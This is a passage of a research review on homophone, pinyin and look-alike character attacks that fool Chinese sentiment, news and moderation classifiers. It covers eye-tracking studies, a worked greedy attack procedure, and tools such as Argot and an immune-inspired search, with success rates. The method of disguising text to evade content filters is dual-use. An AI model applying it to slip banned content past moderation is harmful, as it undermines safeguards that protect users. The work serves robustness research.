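Abbreviating a word to the first letter of each pinyin syllable leaves the reader with too many candidates. Pinyin syllables can begin with any letter except i, u and v, so there are 23 × 23 = 529 possible two-letter codes. Dividing the 42,163 two-syllable dictionary entries among them gives an average of about 80 words per code. Besides gambling and spinach, bc could stand for 保存 (bǎocún, "to save"), 白菜 (báicài, "Chinese cabbage") or 编程 (biānchéng, "programming"). 编程 fits because the abbreviation shortens ch to c, which merges the two initials without any special rule.

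Longer words are much less ambiguous. The table uses the number of entries of each length in the same dictionary.

| Syllables in the word | Possible codes | Dictionary entries | Average entries per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 529 | 42,163 | 80 |
| 3 | 12,167 | 5,977 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 279,841 | 5,761 | 0.02 |

This helps explain why gwy is a workable abbreviation for 公务员 ("civil servant"). But the averages are too optimistic for real posts, because people also abbreviate names, slang and whole phrases that no dictionary lists. Some letters also begin syllables far more often than others, so popular codes have more meanings than average.

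Full pinyin falls between the two. The spelling bocai gives the attacker only one form, as the abbreviation bc does, but the reader has to consider only words pronounced bo cai, in any tones.

### Many substitutions, but predictable ones

Guo and colleagues object that such rules produce only simple, predictable substitutions, and the large numbers above don't refute this. All 98 altered versions of 博彩 have the same tone-free pinyin, bocai, and anyone who knows the rule can list them. A program that swaps one character for another also can't produce "eye" for 爱 ("love") or 88 for 拜拜 ("bye-bye").

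The objection is weaker for near-homophones. Of the 19 replacements in an average tone-free class, about 14 differ from the original in tone. Tone-free matching misses near-homophones with a different consonant or ending, but Argot's additional rules cover many of those.

A more serious weakness may be how programs choose among the candidates. People settled on "spinach", a common word that is slightly absurd in a betting advertisement. A program that picks at random from the 98 alternatives would choose it about 1% of the time and usually produce something like "neck tread".

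## Why do readers recover a meaning that the classifier loses?

A reader who comes across a wrong character can use its sound, its shape and the rest of the sentence to work out the intended word. Most classifiers can use only the rest of the sentence. Experiments suggest that sound helps adult readers only partly, and mostly after the wrong character has already disrupted their reading.

### How people read a wrong character

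Psychologists study this with eye tracking, using a camera to record where people look as they read and for how long. They put a wrong character into a sentence and measure how much extra time readers spend on it. If a homophone slows readers down less than an unrelated character does, its sound has presumably helped them.

In *Reliance on orthography and phonology in reading of Chinese*, Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2018) tested 36 university students and 36 third-graders on 88 sentences. In most of them, the first character of a two-character word was wrong. For example, the 木 in 木偶 (mù'ǒu, "puppet") could be replaced with 水 (shuǐ, "water"), which looks like 木, with 目 (mù, "eye"), which sounds like it, or with 及 (jí, "and"), which does neither. The wrong characters were about as common as the right ones and had about as many strokes.

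The students looked at the altered word for 452 milliseconds before moving on if it contained a homophone and 460 if it contained an unrelated character, a difference that is not statistically significant. A shared sound helped only on the next word, where they spent 347 milliseconds after a homophone and 408 after an unrelated character. A similar shape, by contrast, helped on the altered word itself.

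Yan, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Phonological Coding during Sentence Reading in Chinese Deaf Readers*, found a similar delay in one group of 34 hearing students, whose average age was about 17. In a sentence about sunshine falling on grassland, 阳光 (yángguāng, "sunshine") became either 洋光 (yángguāng, literally "ocean light") or 绝光, which begins with the unrelated character 绝 (jué). The homophone had no significant advantage when students first looked at the word. But when rereading was included, an unrelated character added 415 milliseconds to the time spent on the word, while a homophone added 233, about 44% less.

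The table gives average times in milliseconds for these two experiments and a third.

| Study and measure | Correct | Similar shape | Same sound | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, students: altered word, before moving on | 298 | 396 | 452 | 460 |
| Zhou and colleagues, students: next word, before moving on | 295 | 354 | 347 | 408 |
| Yan and colleagues, hearing students aged about 17: altered word, with rereading | 426 | not tested | 659 | 841 |
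| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The role of orthographic and phonological processing during reading Chinese sentences*: altered word, with rereading | 336 | 553 | 603 | not tested |

In the third experiment, 32 young adults read 64 test sentences without knowing that some contained errors. Homophones disrupted their reading more than similar-looking characters did, and much more than characters with a missing stroke. Zhang and colleagues conclude that readers recognise Chinese words mainly by shape, and that sound plays a weaker, more limited role. They did not test unrelated characters, so their results show that sound helps less than shape but do not measure how much it helps.

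These readers took only 3.0 seconds to read a sentence even when it contained a homophone, compared with 2.6 seconds for a sentence without an error. They answered 98% of the comprehension questions correctly, but only a third of the sentences were followed by questions, and some of those sentences had no error.

One explanation for the delay is that readers of Chinese activate a character's sound only after they have fully identified the character. Readers of English begin to activate sound while they are still identifying letters, according to *Mechanisms at the core of the Chinese script invention*. On this account, someone reading 洋光 must recognise 洋 ("ocean") before its sound can lead them to 阳. Researchers still disagree about the timing. *Parafoveal Processing in Chinese Sentence Reading* reports that readers extract sound early from radicals, the components of characters, but Zhang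 and colleagues note that most findings of early sound activation have been difficult to replicate. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to someone reading a disguised advertisement, as long as the sound eventually helps them recover the intended word.

Sound helps some readers more than others. The third-graders spent less time on the word before the altered one when the substitute was a homophone (538 milliseconds) than when it was an unrelated character (586 milliseconds). They had apparently picked up the homophone's sound before looking directly at it, but the university students showed no sign of doing so. Zhou and colleagues suggest that children depend more on sound because they are used to reading aloud and learn pinyin when they start school.

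In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, homophones did not help deaf students on average. The students spent 732 milliseconds on words with a homophone and 725 on words with an unrelated character. The more fluent readers among them may have benefited slightly, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. A reader who does not use sound may find a homophone no easier to undo than a random character.

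Readers in these experiments had an easier task than readers of many real disguises. Each sentence had 14 to 24 characters and at most one error, and the second character of the altered word was always correct. All 45 homophones that Yan and colleagues used had the same tone as the original. In a real disguise such as 菠菜 ("spinach") for 博彩 ("gambling"), both characters and both tones change, and the result is a real word that does not look like a mistake.

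An experiment on puns is closer to this case. In *Contextual Support for Less Salient Homophones and Pun Humor Appreciation*, some sentences contained a word that did not fit the context but sounded the same as a more familiar word that would have. Readers had more trouble with these sentences than with puns, where the context supports both meanings. Their ratings suggest that they still made sense of some of them by thinking of the familiar word, which was not on the screen.

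### What readers said about attacked texts

Researchers who build attacks care more about whether people still understand the altered text and would give it the same label than about how long it takes to read. To test Argot, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 native speakers, aged about 24, to judge 50 altered texts. On average, 84% of them found a text readable and 91% gave it the same label as the original. They rated how well the texts kept their meaning at 4.6 out of 5.

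However, the volunteers saw each original beside its altered version. Anyone who has just read "gambling" will recognise "spinach" as a substitute, and a volunteer could choose the right label from the original alone. The ratings therefore show that people accept the altered text as a version of the original, which is much easier than recovering the original unaided. The ratings also cover five kinds of change, including synonyms and reordered characters. Sound-based replacements were the most common kind but have no separate rating.

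The remaining 9% of volunteers chose a different label. If people also think that an altered review has become positive, a classifier that labels it positive has not made a mistake. But some of these volunteers may have disagreed with the original label even if the text had not been altered, and the study has no ratings of unaltered texts to show how often that happens.

Liu and colleagues had homophone attacks rated separately from other types. Four volunteers scored 30 successful attacks of each type on shopping reviews, and again on news. They rated consistency (how well the original label still fits the altered text) and fluency (how coherent the sentence is) from 1 to 5.

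| Replacement | Reviews: consistency | Reviews: fluency | News: consistency | News: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone or near-homophone | 4.44 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 3.57 |
| Similar-looking character | 3.75 | 3.31 | 3.90 | 3.73 |
| Synonym from a word database | 2.94 | 2.69 | 3.10 | 3.07 |
| Word suggested by a language model | 3.41 | 3.70 | 3.20 | 3.90 |

Replacements based on sound preserved the label best in both kinds of text. Synonyms did worst, even though they are meant to keep the meaning. Liu and colleagues explain that the classifiers could handle common synonyms, so the attack often succeeded only with distant ones. In one review, it changed the description of a screen from "terrible" (糟糕) to "mediocre" (下乘).

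A reader has no reason to doubt that the customer meant "mediocre". But if a review complains that a phone is prone to 四机 (sìjī, "four machine"), the phrase is so strange that the reader looks for another interpretation and soon finds 死机 (sǐjī, "to crash"). A nonsensical replacement can therefore preserve the meaning better than a sensible one.

These scores come from very few people and texts, and all the attacks started from the same originals. A volunteer who scored several types of attack may have read several versions of one review, each with different words altered, and could have worked out the original by comparing them.

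### Where readers fail

The Weibo experiment showed that readers can often follow the gist of a disguised post without recovering every keyword. They have more trouble as the number of wrong characters grows. Xiao and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters in each sentence of ToxiCloakCN because they judged, without a reading test, that higher rates made sentences difficult to understand. Such a limit is to be expected, because each wrong character gives readers one more character to work out and removes context that would help them work out the others.

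The clues disappear quickly as the replacement rate rises. If the wrong characters were spread at random, the probability that a two-character word would lose both characters would be 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% at a replacement rate of 30%, and 36% at 60%. In the eye-tracking experiments, no two-character word lost both characters.

Unfamiliar initials probably give readers more trouble than homophones, though none of these experiments or ratings included initials. A reader who knows that bc means "gambling" understands it immediately, but anyone else must choose among dozens of words from context alone. The homophone 菠菜 at least gives the reader two complete syllables.

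A replacement can also fail by producing ordinary Chinese. If a customer writes 全不好 (quán bù hǎo, "none of it is good") and an attack replaces 不 with 部, the result is 全部好, "all of it is good". A reader would have no reason to suspect a substitution, because 全部 (quánbù) is the normal word for "all".

Polyphonic characters also cause occasional failures. Liu and colleagues found in their results a few replacements based on the wrong reading. They regard these as false successes because a reader can't recover the word from its sound.

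### Why two characters with one sound get unrelated vectors

Unlike a person, a BERT classifier processes 部好 by looking up each character's row in an embedding table. Replacing 不 with 部 swaps one row for another, and whether the two rows contain similar numbers depends on training.

BERT learns to predict hidden characters, which tends to give similar vectors to characters that appear in similar contexts. Synonyms often share contexts, which helps explain why classifiers can handle the common ones. But 不 typically comes before a verb or adjective, while 部 appears in words such as 部门 (bùmén, "department") and 全部 ("all"). The prediction task does not bring their vectors closer just because they sound the same. Typing errors in the training text may weakly link some homophones, but correct uses are far more common.

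When the model is later trained on labelled reviews, it learns from those containing 不好 ("not good") to associate 不 with complaints. It does not learn the same association for 部, because 部 has its own embedding row and mostly appears in other sentences.

The model could in principle work out from context that 部 is wrong. BERT gets some practice at this because its training replaces a small share of the characters in the text with random ones and has the model predict the originals. But these replacements are chosen without regard to sound, so the training doesn't teach the model to use a wrong character's pronunciation to recover the right one.

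Context alone is often not enough to recover a replaced character. If the first character of a two-character comment is missing and the second is 好 ("good"), the comment could be 不好 ("not good"), 很好 ("very good") or 真好 ("really good"). A reader who sees 部好 can rule out 很 (hěn) and 真 (zhēn) because neither sounds like 部 (bù). A model without access to pronunciation can't rule them out, and the right label depends on which character was meant. In a longer review, complaints elsewhere in the text may help the model settle on 不好.

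### How one character can carry the label

A much simpler classifier than BERT shows why a single replacement can be enough. Suppose it gives each character a weight and adds the weights up to a score s, where a score above zero means "negative review". It then turns the score into a confidence:

confidence in "negative" = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose a classifier gives 不 a weight of 3, 好 a weight of −2 and 部 a weight of 0. The comment 不好 scores 3 − 2 = 1, so the classifier labels it negative with 73% confidence. Replacing 不 with 部 changes the score to 0 − 2 = −2. Confidence in "negative" falls to 12%, and the label changes to positive.

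In general, replacing a character of weight w with one of weight w′ makes a negative review positive if

w − w′ > s.

A review with several independent complaints has a higher score and is harder to flip. If the comment also contained 慢 (màn, "slow") with a weight of 2.5, its score would be 3.5. Replacing 不 would lower the score to 0.5, and the label would stay negative with a confidence of 62%.

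BERT can depend heavily on one cue, even though its layers let each character affect how the model processes the others instead of adding up fixed weights. The 12-character phone review with 四机 complains that the phone crashes easily, calls are quiet, and it has few functions. The victim model labelled the original negative with 95% confidence. Liu and colleagues' attack changed the label to positive, with 84% confidence, by replacing only 死 ("to die") with 四 ("four"), although the other two complaints were unchanged.

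News classifiers have similar weak points. Attacks on articles about the politics of a particular region, such as Hong Kong and Macau, succeeded most often when they replaced a character in a place name, perhaps because the name is the clearest sign of which region an article is about.

### Broken words and Latin fragments

A word-based model can lose even more from a single replacement. It has one vector for the whole word 死机 ("to crash"). Replacing 死 with 四 produces 四机, which is not a word, so a segmenter would probably split it into 四 ("four") and 机 ("machine"), and the input would no longer include the vector for "crash". If the segmenter keeps an unfamiliar string together, the model typically gives it the same vector as every other unknown word. A character-based model still receives 机 in its usual place.

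The replacement character may also form a word with its neighbour. In 全不好 ("none of it is good"), the segmenter would normally treat 不 as a separate word or attach it to 好. If 部 replaces 不, the segmenter would probably find 全部 ("all") and leave 好 ("good") on its own. The model then receives words that suggest a positive opinion, with no trace of the negation.

This helps explain why Zhang and colleagues could fool word-based models by changing a smaller share of the characters than they needed to change for character-based models. But word-based models do not always split a disguised word. 菠菜 is in the dictionary, so the segmenter keeps it whole and the model uses a well-trained vector for "spinach", learned mostly from texts about food.

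Pinyin substitution replaces Chinese characters with Latin letters. BERT's tokenizer splits an unfamiliar string of letters by taking the longest piece from the start that is in its vocabulary, then doing the same with the remainder. The resulting pieces may not match the pinyin syllables. Depending on the vocabulary, bocai might be split into bo and cai, or into boca and i.

Even when the classifier's vocabulary contains pinyin syllables as whole tokens, it doesn't connect bo with 博 or cai with 彩. The model learned its vectors for these tokens from whatever Latin-script text was in the training data, including English words, product names and abbreviations. For example, se, the first syllable of se qing (色情, "pornography"), also appears in the name of the iPhone SE.

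A reader who sounds out bocai hears the same two syllables, apart from tone, as in 博彩 and 菠菜. These three spellings and the abbreviation bc share no tokens in the classifier's input. Unless something else links them, the classifier needs examples of each spelling in a gambling context to learn that they can mean the same thing.

### What language models know about pronunciation

Large language models are more likely to make the connection. Their training text includes dictionaries, textbooks and web pages that print characters next to their pinyin, so they can learn pronunciations. But a model may correctly state that 四 is sì and 死 is sǐ and still fail to use this when processing a review. To restore the original word, it must detect that 四机 makes no sense, generate words that sound similar, and pick one that fits.

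Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work finding that language models recognise pinyin but struggle with pronunciation, and so have difficulty correcting sound-based errors. This fits their own finding that adding pinyin to a prompt did not generally help. In their view, models struggle with disguised text mainly because they predict each word from the preceding ones, and an unexpected character disrupts those predictions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately from a lack of knowledge about pronunciation.

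In one of their examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used sound and still misread a disguised comment. It read the characters 家爆 (jiā bào) as 家暴 (jiābào), which sounds identical and is short for "domestic violence". A human annotator explained that the two characters belonged to different words, with 爆 starting the second. The model still correctly labelled the comment offensive, partly because of an insult elsewhere in it, so a correct label does not prove that a model has recovered the meaning.

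More recent work suggests that training can reduce the problem. In *PhonoThink*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025) report that language models frequently fail to resolve ambiguities of sound in Chinese. They trained a model on three sets of basic pronunciation exercises and on worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to strengthen its reasoning.

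The trained model performed about as well as a much larger one. The exercises and the worked examples each improved its performance, which suggests that knowing how characters sound and applying that knowledge are partly separate skills. The improvement also suggests that the weakness is not built into language models, and later models may have less of it even without special training.

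## How does an automated attack work, and how often does it fool sentiment and news classifiers?

Changing one character flipped the label of the phone review with 四机 ("four machine"), but an attack program has to find which character to change. It submits altered versions of the text to the classifier and uses the confidence the classifier returns to decide which words to change and how.

### The greedy procedure

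Most published attacks on Chinese classifiers use some version of these steps:

1. Split the text into words with a segmenter.
2. Delete or mask one word at a time, and record how far the confidence in the original label falls.
3. Start with the word whose removal lowered the confidence most.
4. Try each candidate replacement for that word, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise go on to the next word.

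The attack fails if it runs out of words to replace before the label changes. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best option at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

Write P(y | x) for the classifier's confidence in the original label y for text x, and x₋ᵢ for the text without word i. The importance of word i is then

importance(i) = P(y | x) − P(y | x₋ᵢ).

Argot scores a word's importance by deleting it and subtracting the classifier's resulting confidence from its original confidence, P(y | x). Liu and colleagues replace the word with a marker for an unknown token and subtract the resulting confidence from 1. Subtracting from 1 instead of P(y | x) adds the same amount to every word's score, so it doesn't change the order.

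However, deleting and masking can produce different orders. Deleting 不 ("not") from 不好 ("not good") leaves 好 ("good"), while masking it leaves a gap that could be filled by "not" or "very".

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, the segmenter divides the review 味道不好，送餐慢 (wèidào bù hǎo, sòngcān màn), "tastes bad, slow delivery", into five words, and the classifier labels it negative with a confidence of 0.90. All the confidences in this example are invented.

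| Deleted word | Meaning | Confidence in "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 味道 | taste | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 不 | not | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 好 | good | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| 送餐 | meal delivery | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 慢 | slow | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The program first tries replacing 不 with 部 (bù, "department"), 布 (bù, "cloth") and 步 (bù, "step"), which lower the confidence to 0.57, 0.66 and 0.61. It keeps 部 because it lowers the confidence most, but the label is still negative.

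The program next tries replacements for 慢. With 部 already in place, 漫 (màn, "to overflow") gives 0.52, 曼 (màn, "graceful") gives 0.55 and 满 (mǎn, "full") gives 0.38. The program keeps 满, which changes the label to positive with a confidence of 0.62. The final text is 味道部好，送餐满.

The program could replace 慢 with 满 only because it ignored tone, since 满 is in the third tone and 慢 in the fourth. If it had been required to match the tone, it would have kept 漫, which left the review classified as negative at 0.52, and moved on to 味道.

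This attack needed 12 queries: one for the original text, five for the deletions and six for the candidates. With three candidates for every word, there would be 4⁵ − 1 = 1,023 altered texts to try. In general, for n words with S candidates each, the greedy procedure needs at most

1 + n + nS

queries. For a review of 50 words with five candidates each, that is 301 queries, compared with about 8 × 10³⁸ possible altered texts. The price is that the program may miss a successful combination, or change more words than necessary.

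### Other ways to choose the next word

An important word may not have a good replacement. A program may start with a word that strongly affects the classifier's prediction but has only one or two homophones, none of which lowers the classifier's confidence much.

One of the attacks that Zhang and colleagues used to test RoChBert avoids this. It first finds the best replacement for each word, then ranks the words by how far those replacements lower the confidence. A related formula multiplies the two considerations:

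score(i) = [e^I(i) / (e^I(1) + … + e^I(n))] × D(i).

Here I(i) is the importance of word i, measured by masking it, and D(i) is how much its best replacement lowers the classifier's confidence. A word without an effective replacement gets a score near zero, however important it is. Cao, Dawa and colleagues (2024) used this formula to attack classifiers for Tibetan in *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models*.

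The ranking of words by importance can also become outdated as the text changes. Once 部 has replaced 不, the classifier may depend more on 慢. Argot partly avoids this by working in rounds. In each round, it tries five kinds of change on every important word. If none changes the label, it keeps only the most effective one and starts another round from the new text.

A white-box attacker can rank the words without deleting any. The model's internals reveal how quickly the confidence would change if the numbers in a word's vector changed slightly. For a word i whose vector has d numbers, xᵢ₁ to xᵢd, the score is

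√[(∂P/∂xᵢ₁)² + … + (∂P/∂xᵢd)²],

where each term measures the effect of one number. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Generation of Adversarial Readable Chinese Texts*, an extended study of Argot, obtained all these scores for a text with a single calculation. The black-box version needs one query per word.

### WordHandling and CWordAttacker

Two early attacks became standard baselines for later ones. WordHandling, from 2019, replaced important words with homophones. CWordAttacker, from 2020, used deletion scores and replaced words with their pinyin or with traditional characters, according to Cao and colleagues. Traditional characters are the older forms still standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, such as 機 for 机 ("machine"). They sound and mean the same as the simplified forms but usually have different IDs, so CWordAttacker's results don't measure the effect of sound alone.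 A later attack, *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024), also uses pinyin, such as you zhi for 幼稚 (yòuzhì, "childish"), and adds initials.

The two early attacks had modest effects when other researchers reran them. In *Character-level Adversarial Samples Generation Approach for Chinese Text Classification* (2023), Zhang, Wu and colleagues tried them on 11 sentiment models, using hotel reviews, Weibo comments and product reviews. WordHandling lowered accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points and CWordAttacker by 3 to 14.

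An attack's success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that it causes the model to mislabel, which differs from the fall in accuracy. For example, WordHandling reduced one model's accuracy on hotel reviews from 83.2% to 76.3%. If the attack corrected none of the model's original mistakes, it flipped about 7 of every 83 correct labels, a success rate of about 8%.

These reruns may underestimate both attacks, because they were meant to show that a new method was better, and researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than its competitors.

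### PGAS changes the reading, not the text

PGAS, a new method, exploits polyphonic characters. Zhang and colleagues state that they changed only the characters' readings and meanings, not the characters themselves. The attack lowered accuracy by 12 to 29 points and beat all four competing attacks on every model and dataset.

PGAS treats each reading of a polyphonic character as a separate character with its own vector. It then gives the model the vector for a different reading. In 银行 (yínháng, "bank"), it would replace the vector for háng with the one for xíng, the reading used in 行人 ("pedestrian"). The text that readers see doesn't change.

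A person posting a comment can't do this, because they submit only characters and the classifier itself converts them into vectors. If the text doesn't change, neither does the label. PGAS shows that its victim models are sensitive to wrong information about pronunciation, but not that anyone could evade them by respelling a text. The finding may matter more for classifiers that deliberately use pinyin, because choosing the wrong reading of a polyphonic character could cause errors without any attack.

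### Argot against sentiment and news models

Argot replaces words with similar-sounding words, similar-looking words or synonyms, splits characters into their components, and reorders the characters within a word. Zhang and colleagues first tested it on models that classify reviews of hotels, books and electronic products as positive or negative. They used 80% of their 31,659 reviews for training.

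The attack targeted two older types of neural network. A convolutional network (CNN) detects short patterns of neighbouring characters or words, while a long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the text in order and retains information from earlier parts.

| Victim model | Accuracy before attack | Attack success rate | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, character-based | 89% | 93.7% | 14% |
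| CNN, word-based | 90% | 98.3% | 9% |
| LSTM, character-based | 90% | 99.7% | 13% |
| LSTM, word-based | 90% | 99.1% | 9% |

The reviews averaged about 80 characters, so 9% to 14% of a review is roughly 7 to 11 characters. At the reported speeds, attacking a review of that length would take 17 to 46 seconds.

For news, the researchers tested Argot on the harder task of making a classifier assign a particular wrong label. They used articles on public affairs, education, finance, society and sport, which averaged about 1,000 characters. Against a character-based CNN, Argot turned every public affairs article into a "society" article by changing 10% of the characters, or about 100 in an article of average length. Turning education into sport succeeded in only 84% of attempts and required changing 37% of the characters. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because public affairs and society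 overlap, while education and sport have little in common.

Argot often uses similar-sounding words, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the large number of candidates. However, when Argot could use only one kind of change, similar-sounding words were less effective than similar-looking ones. In the 2022 study, similar-sounding words alone had a success rate of 70.1% on the character-based CNN, compared with 80.1% for similar-looking words alone and 93.7% for all five kinds of change together.

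Sound and shape are also hard to separate, because many characters share a component that indicates their pronunciation. In one positive review, Argot replaced 很 ("very") with 狠 ("ruthless") three times, and the model then labelled the review negative. The researchers class this as a shape change, but both characters are pronounced hěn.

The 2022 study also tested five models from the BERT family. Argot still succeeded 77% to 81% of the time, less often than against the older networks, but it had to change 32% to 39% of the characters. In an 80-character review, that would be 26 to 31 characters, compared with 7 to 11 for the older networks.

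White-box access improved the attack on the character-based CNN, raising the success rate from 93.7% to 99.7% and lowering the share of changed characters from 14% to 10%. On both word-based models, though, the black-box version had a slightly higher success rate and changed fewer characters. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that white-box attacks do better in general. Deletion is sometimes a better guide, perhaps because the rate at which confidence changes describes only very small changes to a vector, while replacing a word changes it a lot.

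### Homophones alone against BERT

In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported results for each kind of replacement separately, so their tests are more informative about homophones. They attacked 500 shopping reviews classified by a BERT model that was about 90% accurate, then 500 news texts classified by RoBERTa, a variant of BERT trained differently.

They ran each attack with and without a similarity filter. The table gives the success rate, with the share of words changed in brackets.

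| Replacement | Reviews, no filter | Reviews, filter | News, no filter | News, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homophone or near-homophone | 74.1% (54.7%) | 49.6% (38.2%) | 86.2% (49.6%) | 86.2% (49.6%) |
| Similar-looking character | 43.2% (45.7%) | 31.0% (36.6%) | 60.2% (46.5%) | 59.8% (46.6%) |
| Synonym from a word database | 81.2% (32.5%) | 56.5% (28.0%) | 74.9% (37.4%) | 75.0% (36.6%) |
| Word suggested by a language model | 53.7% (40.3%) | 48.0% (28.7%) | 75.4% (40.9%) | 75.8% (40.9%) |
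| All four combined | 96.0% (41.1%) | 87.5% (31.7%) | 98.2% (39.1%) | 98.0% (38.7%) |

Without the filter, homophones fooled the review classifier about three times in four, but only by altering more than half the words. The share of characters changed was probably lower, because the attack can alter a two-character word by replacing one character, as it did with 刺鼻 ("pungent").

Combining all four kinds of replacement worked much better than any of them alone. If no homophone of an important word lowers the classifier's confidence much, a synonym or a similar-looking character may do so.

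The news test is topic classification, since its labels are topics such as sports, culture, financial news and the politics of particular regions. The paper calls it "entailment", which usually means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The paper also gives the number of topics as seven but lists nine.

The news result for homophones is less reliable than the one for reviews. The substituted characters in the shopping review examples sound like the originals, such as 部 for 不 and 四 for 死, but neither of the two news examples contains a homophone. In one, 整 (zhěng, "whole") replaces 澳 (Ào, short for Macau), and the label changes from Hong Kong and Macau politics to sports. In the other, 高 (gāo, "high") replaces 应 (yīng), the first character of 应该 ("should"). These may be mistakes in preparing the examples, or the program may have chosen the wrong characters. If the program chose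 them, some of the 86.2% came from substitutions that a reader can't undo by sound.

### A similarity filter that cannot hear

The filter uses a sentence encoder, a model that converts a whole text into one vector. It compares the vectors a and b of the original and altered texts by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The attack discards any altered text that scores 0.9 or less.

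Like the classifier, the encoder has no direct information that 部 sounds like 不, so it may treat 部好 as having a new meaning, even if a reader easily understands it as "not good".

The results for reviews fit this explanation. The filter lowered the success rate by 24.6 percentage points for homophones and 24.7 for synonyms, even though readers rated homophones best at preserving the original label and synonyms worst. A filter that matched readers' judgement would presumably have rejected many more synonyms.

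The ratings cover only texts that passed the filter, so they do not show whether readers would have accepted the homophone texts it rejected. Successful homophone attacks changed 55% of the words without the filter and 38% with it, so some of the rejected texts may have been very hard to read. The filter may act partly as a limit on the number of changes. To find out how many good texts it rejects, researchers would need to show people the rejected texts without the originals beside them.

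On news, the filter made almost no difference to any of the attacks, even though they changed between a third and a half of the words. Liu and colleagues do not explain why. The encoder may have scored nearly all the altered texts above 0.9, in which case the threshold was too low to ensure that they kept their meaning.

Other automatic measures of quality share this weakness. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assesses meaning with BERTScore, which compares the vectors that a BERT-type model gives to two texts, and fluency by how predictable a text is to GPT-2, an early language model. Neither measure directly tests whether a reader can recover a word from its sound.

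### Searching with a population of texts

Wang and colleagues' own attack changes both the choice of candidate replacements and the search. It encodes each character in 11 symbols for its initial, final, tone, structure, corner shapes and stroke count. The codes for 骛 and 鹜, two rare characters pronounced wù, differ only in the last symbol. The program gives priority to replacements with similar codes, so many of them sound and look like the original.

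The search starts with 40 altered versions of a text, each with one randomly chosen word replaced. In every round, it makes five copies of each of the 20 best versions, usually with another random replacement, and keeps the best of the five. It also replaces some words in each of the 20 weakest versions with words from the best version found so far. Wang and colleagues, who take their terms from the immune system, call this step vaccination. The search ends when a version gets a different label or after 30 rounds.

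The program scores an altered text X as

score(X) = 1 − P(y | X) − 0.5 × r(X),

where r(X) is the share of the population that differs from X in at most three words. The last term penalises texts that resemble many others. It keeps the search from settling too early on one set of changes, which is the main risk of the greedy procedure.

This study also provides the fairest comparison between attacks because it tested them all on the same classifiers, with 500 texts from each dataset and the same rules about which words they could change. The table shows the results for BERT, with the share of characters changed in brackets. The attack by Liu, Cai and Qi is probably the version that combines all four kinds of replacement.

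| Texts (average length) | Argot | Liu, Cai and Qi | Sound-and-shape code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp sentiment texts (108 characters) | 90.4% (19.4%) | 92.5% (22.1%) | 96.2% (13.4%) |
| Ctrip hotel reviews (139) | 96.8% (9.6%) | 97.0% (9.9%) | 97.0% (7.0%) |
| JD shopping reviews (43) | 96.2% (27.1%) | 92.7% (37.4%) | 97.1% (26.7%) |
| Chinanews topics (116) | 89.4% (18.7%) | 90.7% (18.8%) | 93.5% (13.9%) |

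In some of these tests, the new attack succeeded only slightly more often, but it consistently changed fewer characters. Across all five datasets and six victim models, it averaged 97.3% success with 12.3% of characters changed. Argot averaged 94.7% success with 14.9% of characters changed, and the attack by Liu, Cai and Qi averaged 95.0% with 17.9%.

Much of the improvement came from the search. An attack that used the same sound-and-shape candidates but a fixed order based on deletion had a success rate of 88.3% on the ChnSentiCorp texts and changed 23.2% of the characters. A greedy attack may therefore fail on a text even when the candidates it needs are available.

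The better search used 7,334 queries against BERT on Chinanews, presumably the average per text. An operator could notice thousands of nearly identical submissions, or limit how many one account can make.

An attacker who can't query the real classifier may prepare texts on another model and hope they also fool the real one. Wang and colleagues tested this by attacking DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and giving the resulting ChnSentiCorp texts to other models. BERT's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 80.0%, a success rate of about 16% if the attack corrected none of BERT's original errors. The same attack succeeded 96% of the time when it could query BERT directly. Texts prepared with Argot lowered BERT's accuracy only to 86.3%.

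### Homophones with a pinyin ending

In a more recent attack, described in *Multimodal adversarial example generation method for Chinese text classification*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace a character with a homophone and add the syllable's final in Latin letters. For example, 不合理 (bù hélǐ, "unreasonable") becomes 步u合理, and 方便 (fāngbiàn, "convenient") becomes 放ang便. The letters repeat part of the sound, which may help a reader, but add an unfamiliar token to the classifier's input.

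In one computer review, the customer warns that a fault can make the system impossible to enter, 进不去 (jìn bu qù). The attack changed this phrase to 进步u去, and BERT's label changed from negative (83%) to positive (61%). The replacement accidentally created the favourable word 进步 (jìnbù, "progress").

The full method also uses similar-looking characters and words close in meaning. According to Wang and colleagues' abstract, it chooses where to make changes by combining the victim classifier's confidence with how varied a language model's predictions are when the word is hidden. It fooled BERT on 63.7% of shopping reviews, 65.8% of hotel reviews and 44.2% of news texts, changing 15% to 18% of each text on average. Human readers correctly labelled 94.0% of the altered shopping reviews and 95.2% of the originals.

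When Wang and colleagues ran the attack without a sentence-similarity filter, its success rate rose by at most 0.4 percentage points on reviews and did not change on news. By contrast, the filter made a 24.6-point difference for homophones in the 2023 tests. When the filter rejects a homophone, an attack with several kinds of replacement has more alternatives to try than one confined to homophones.

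### One attack, several success rates

It would be a mistake to rank these attacks by the rates in their own papers. Even the same attack on the same type of model can produce very different results:

| Attack on BERT | Test by | Texts | Success rate | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argot | Liu and colleagues, 2022 | probably mixed reviews | 81.5% | 37% |
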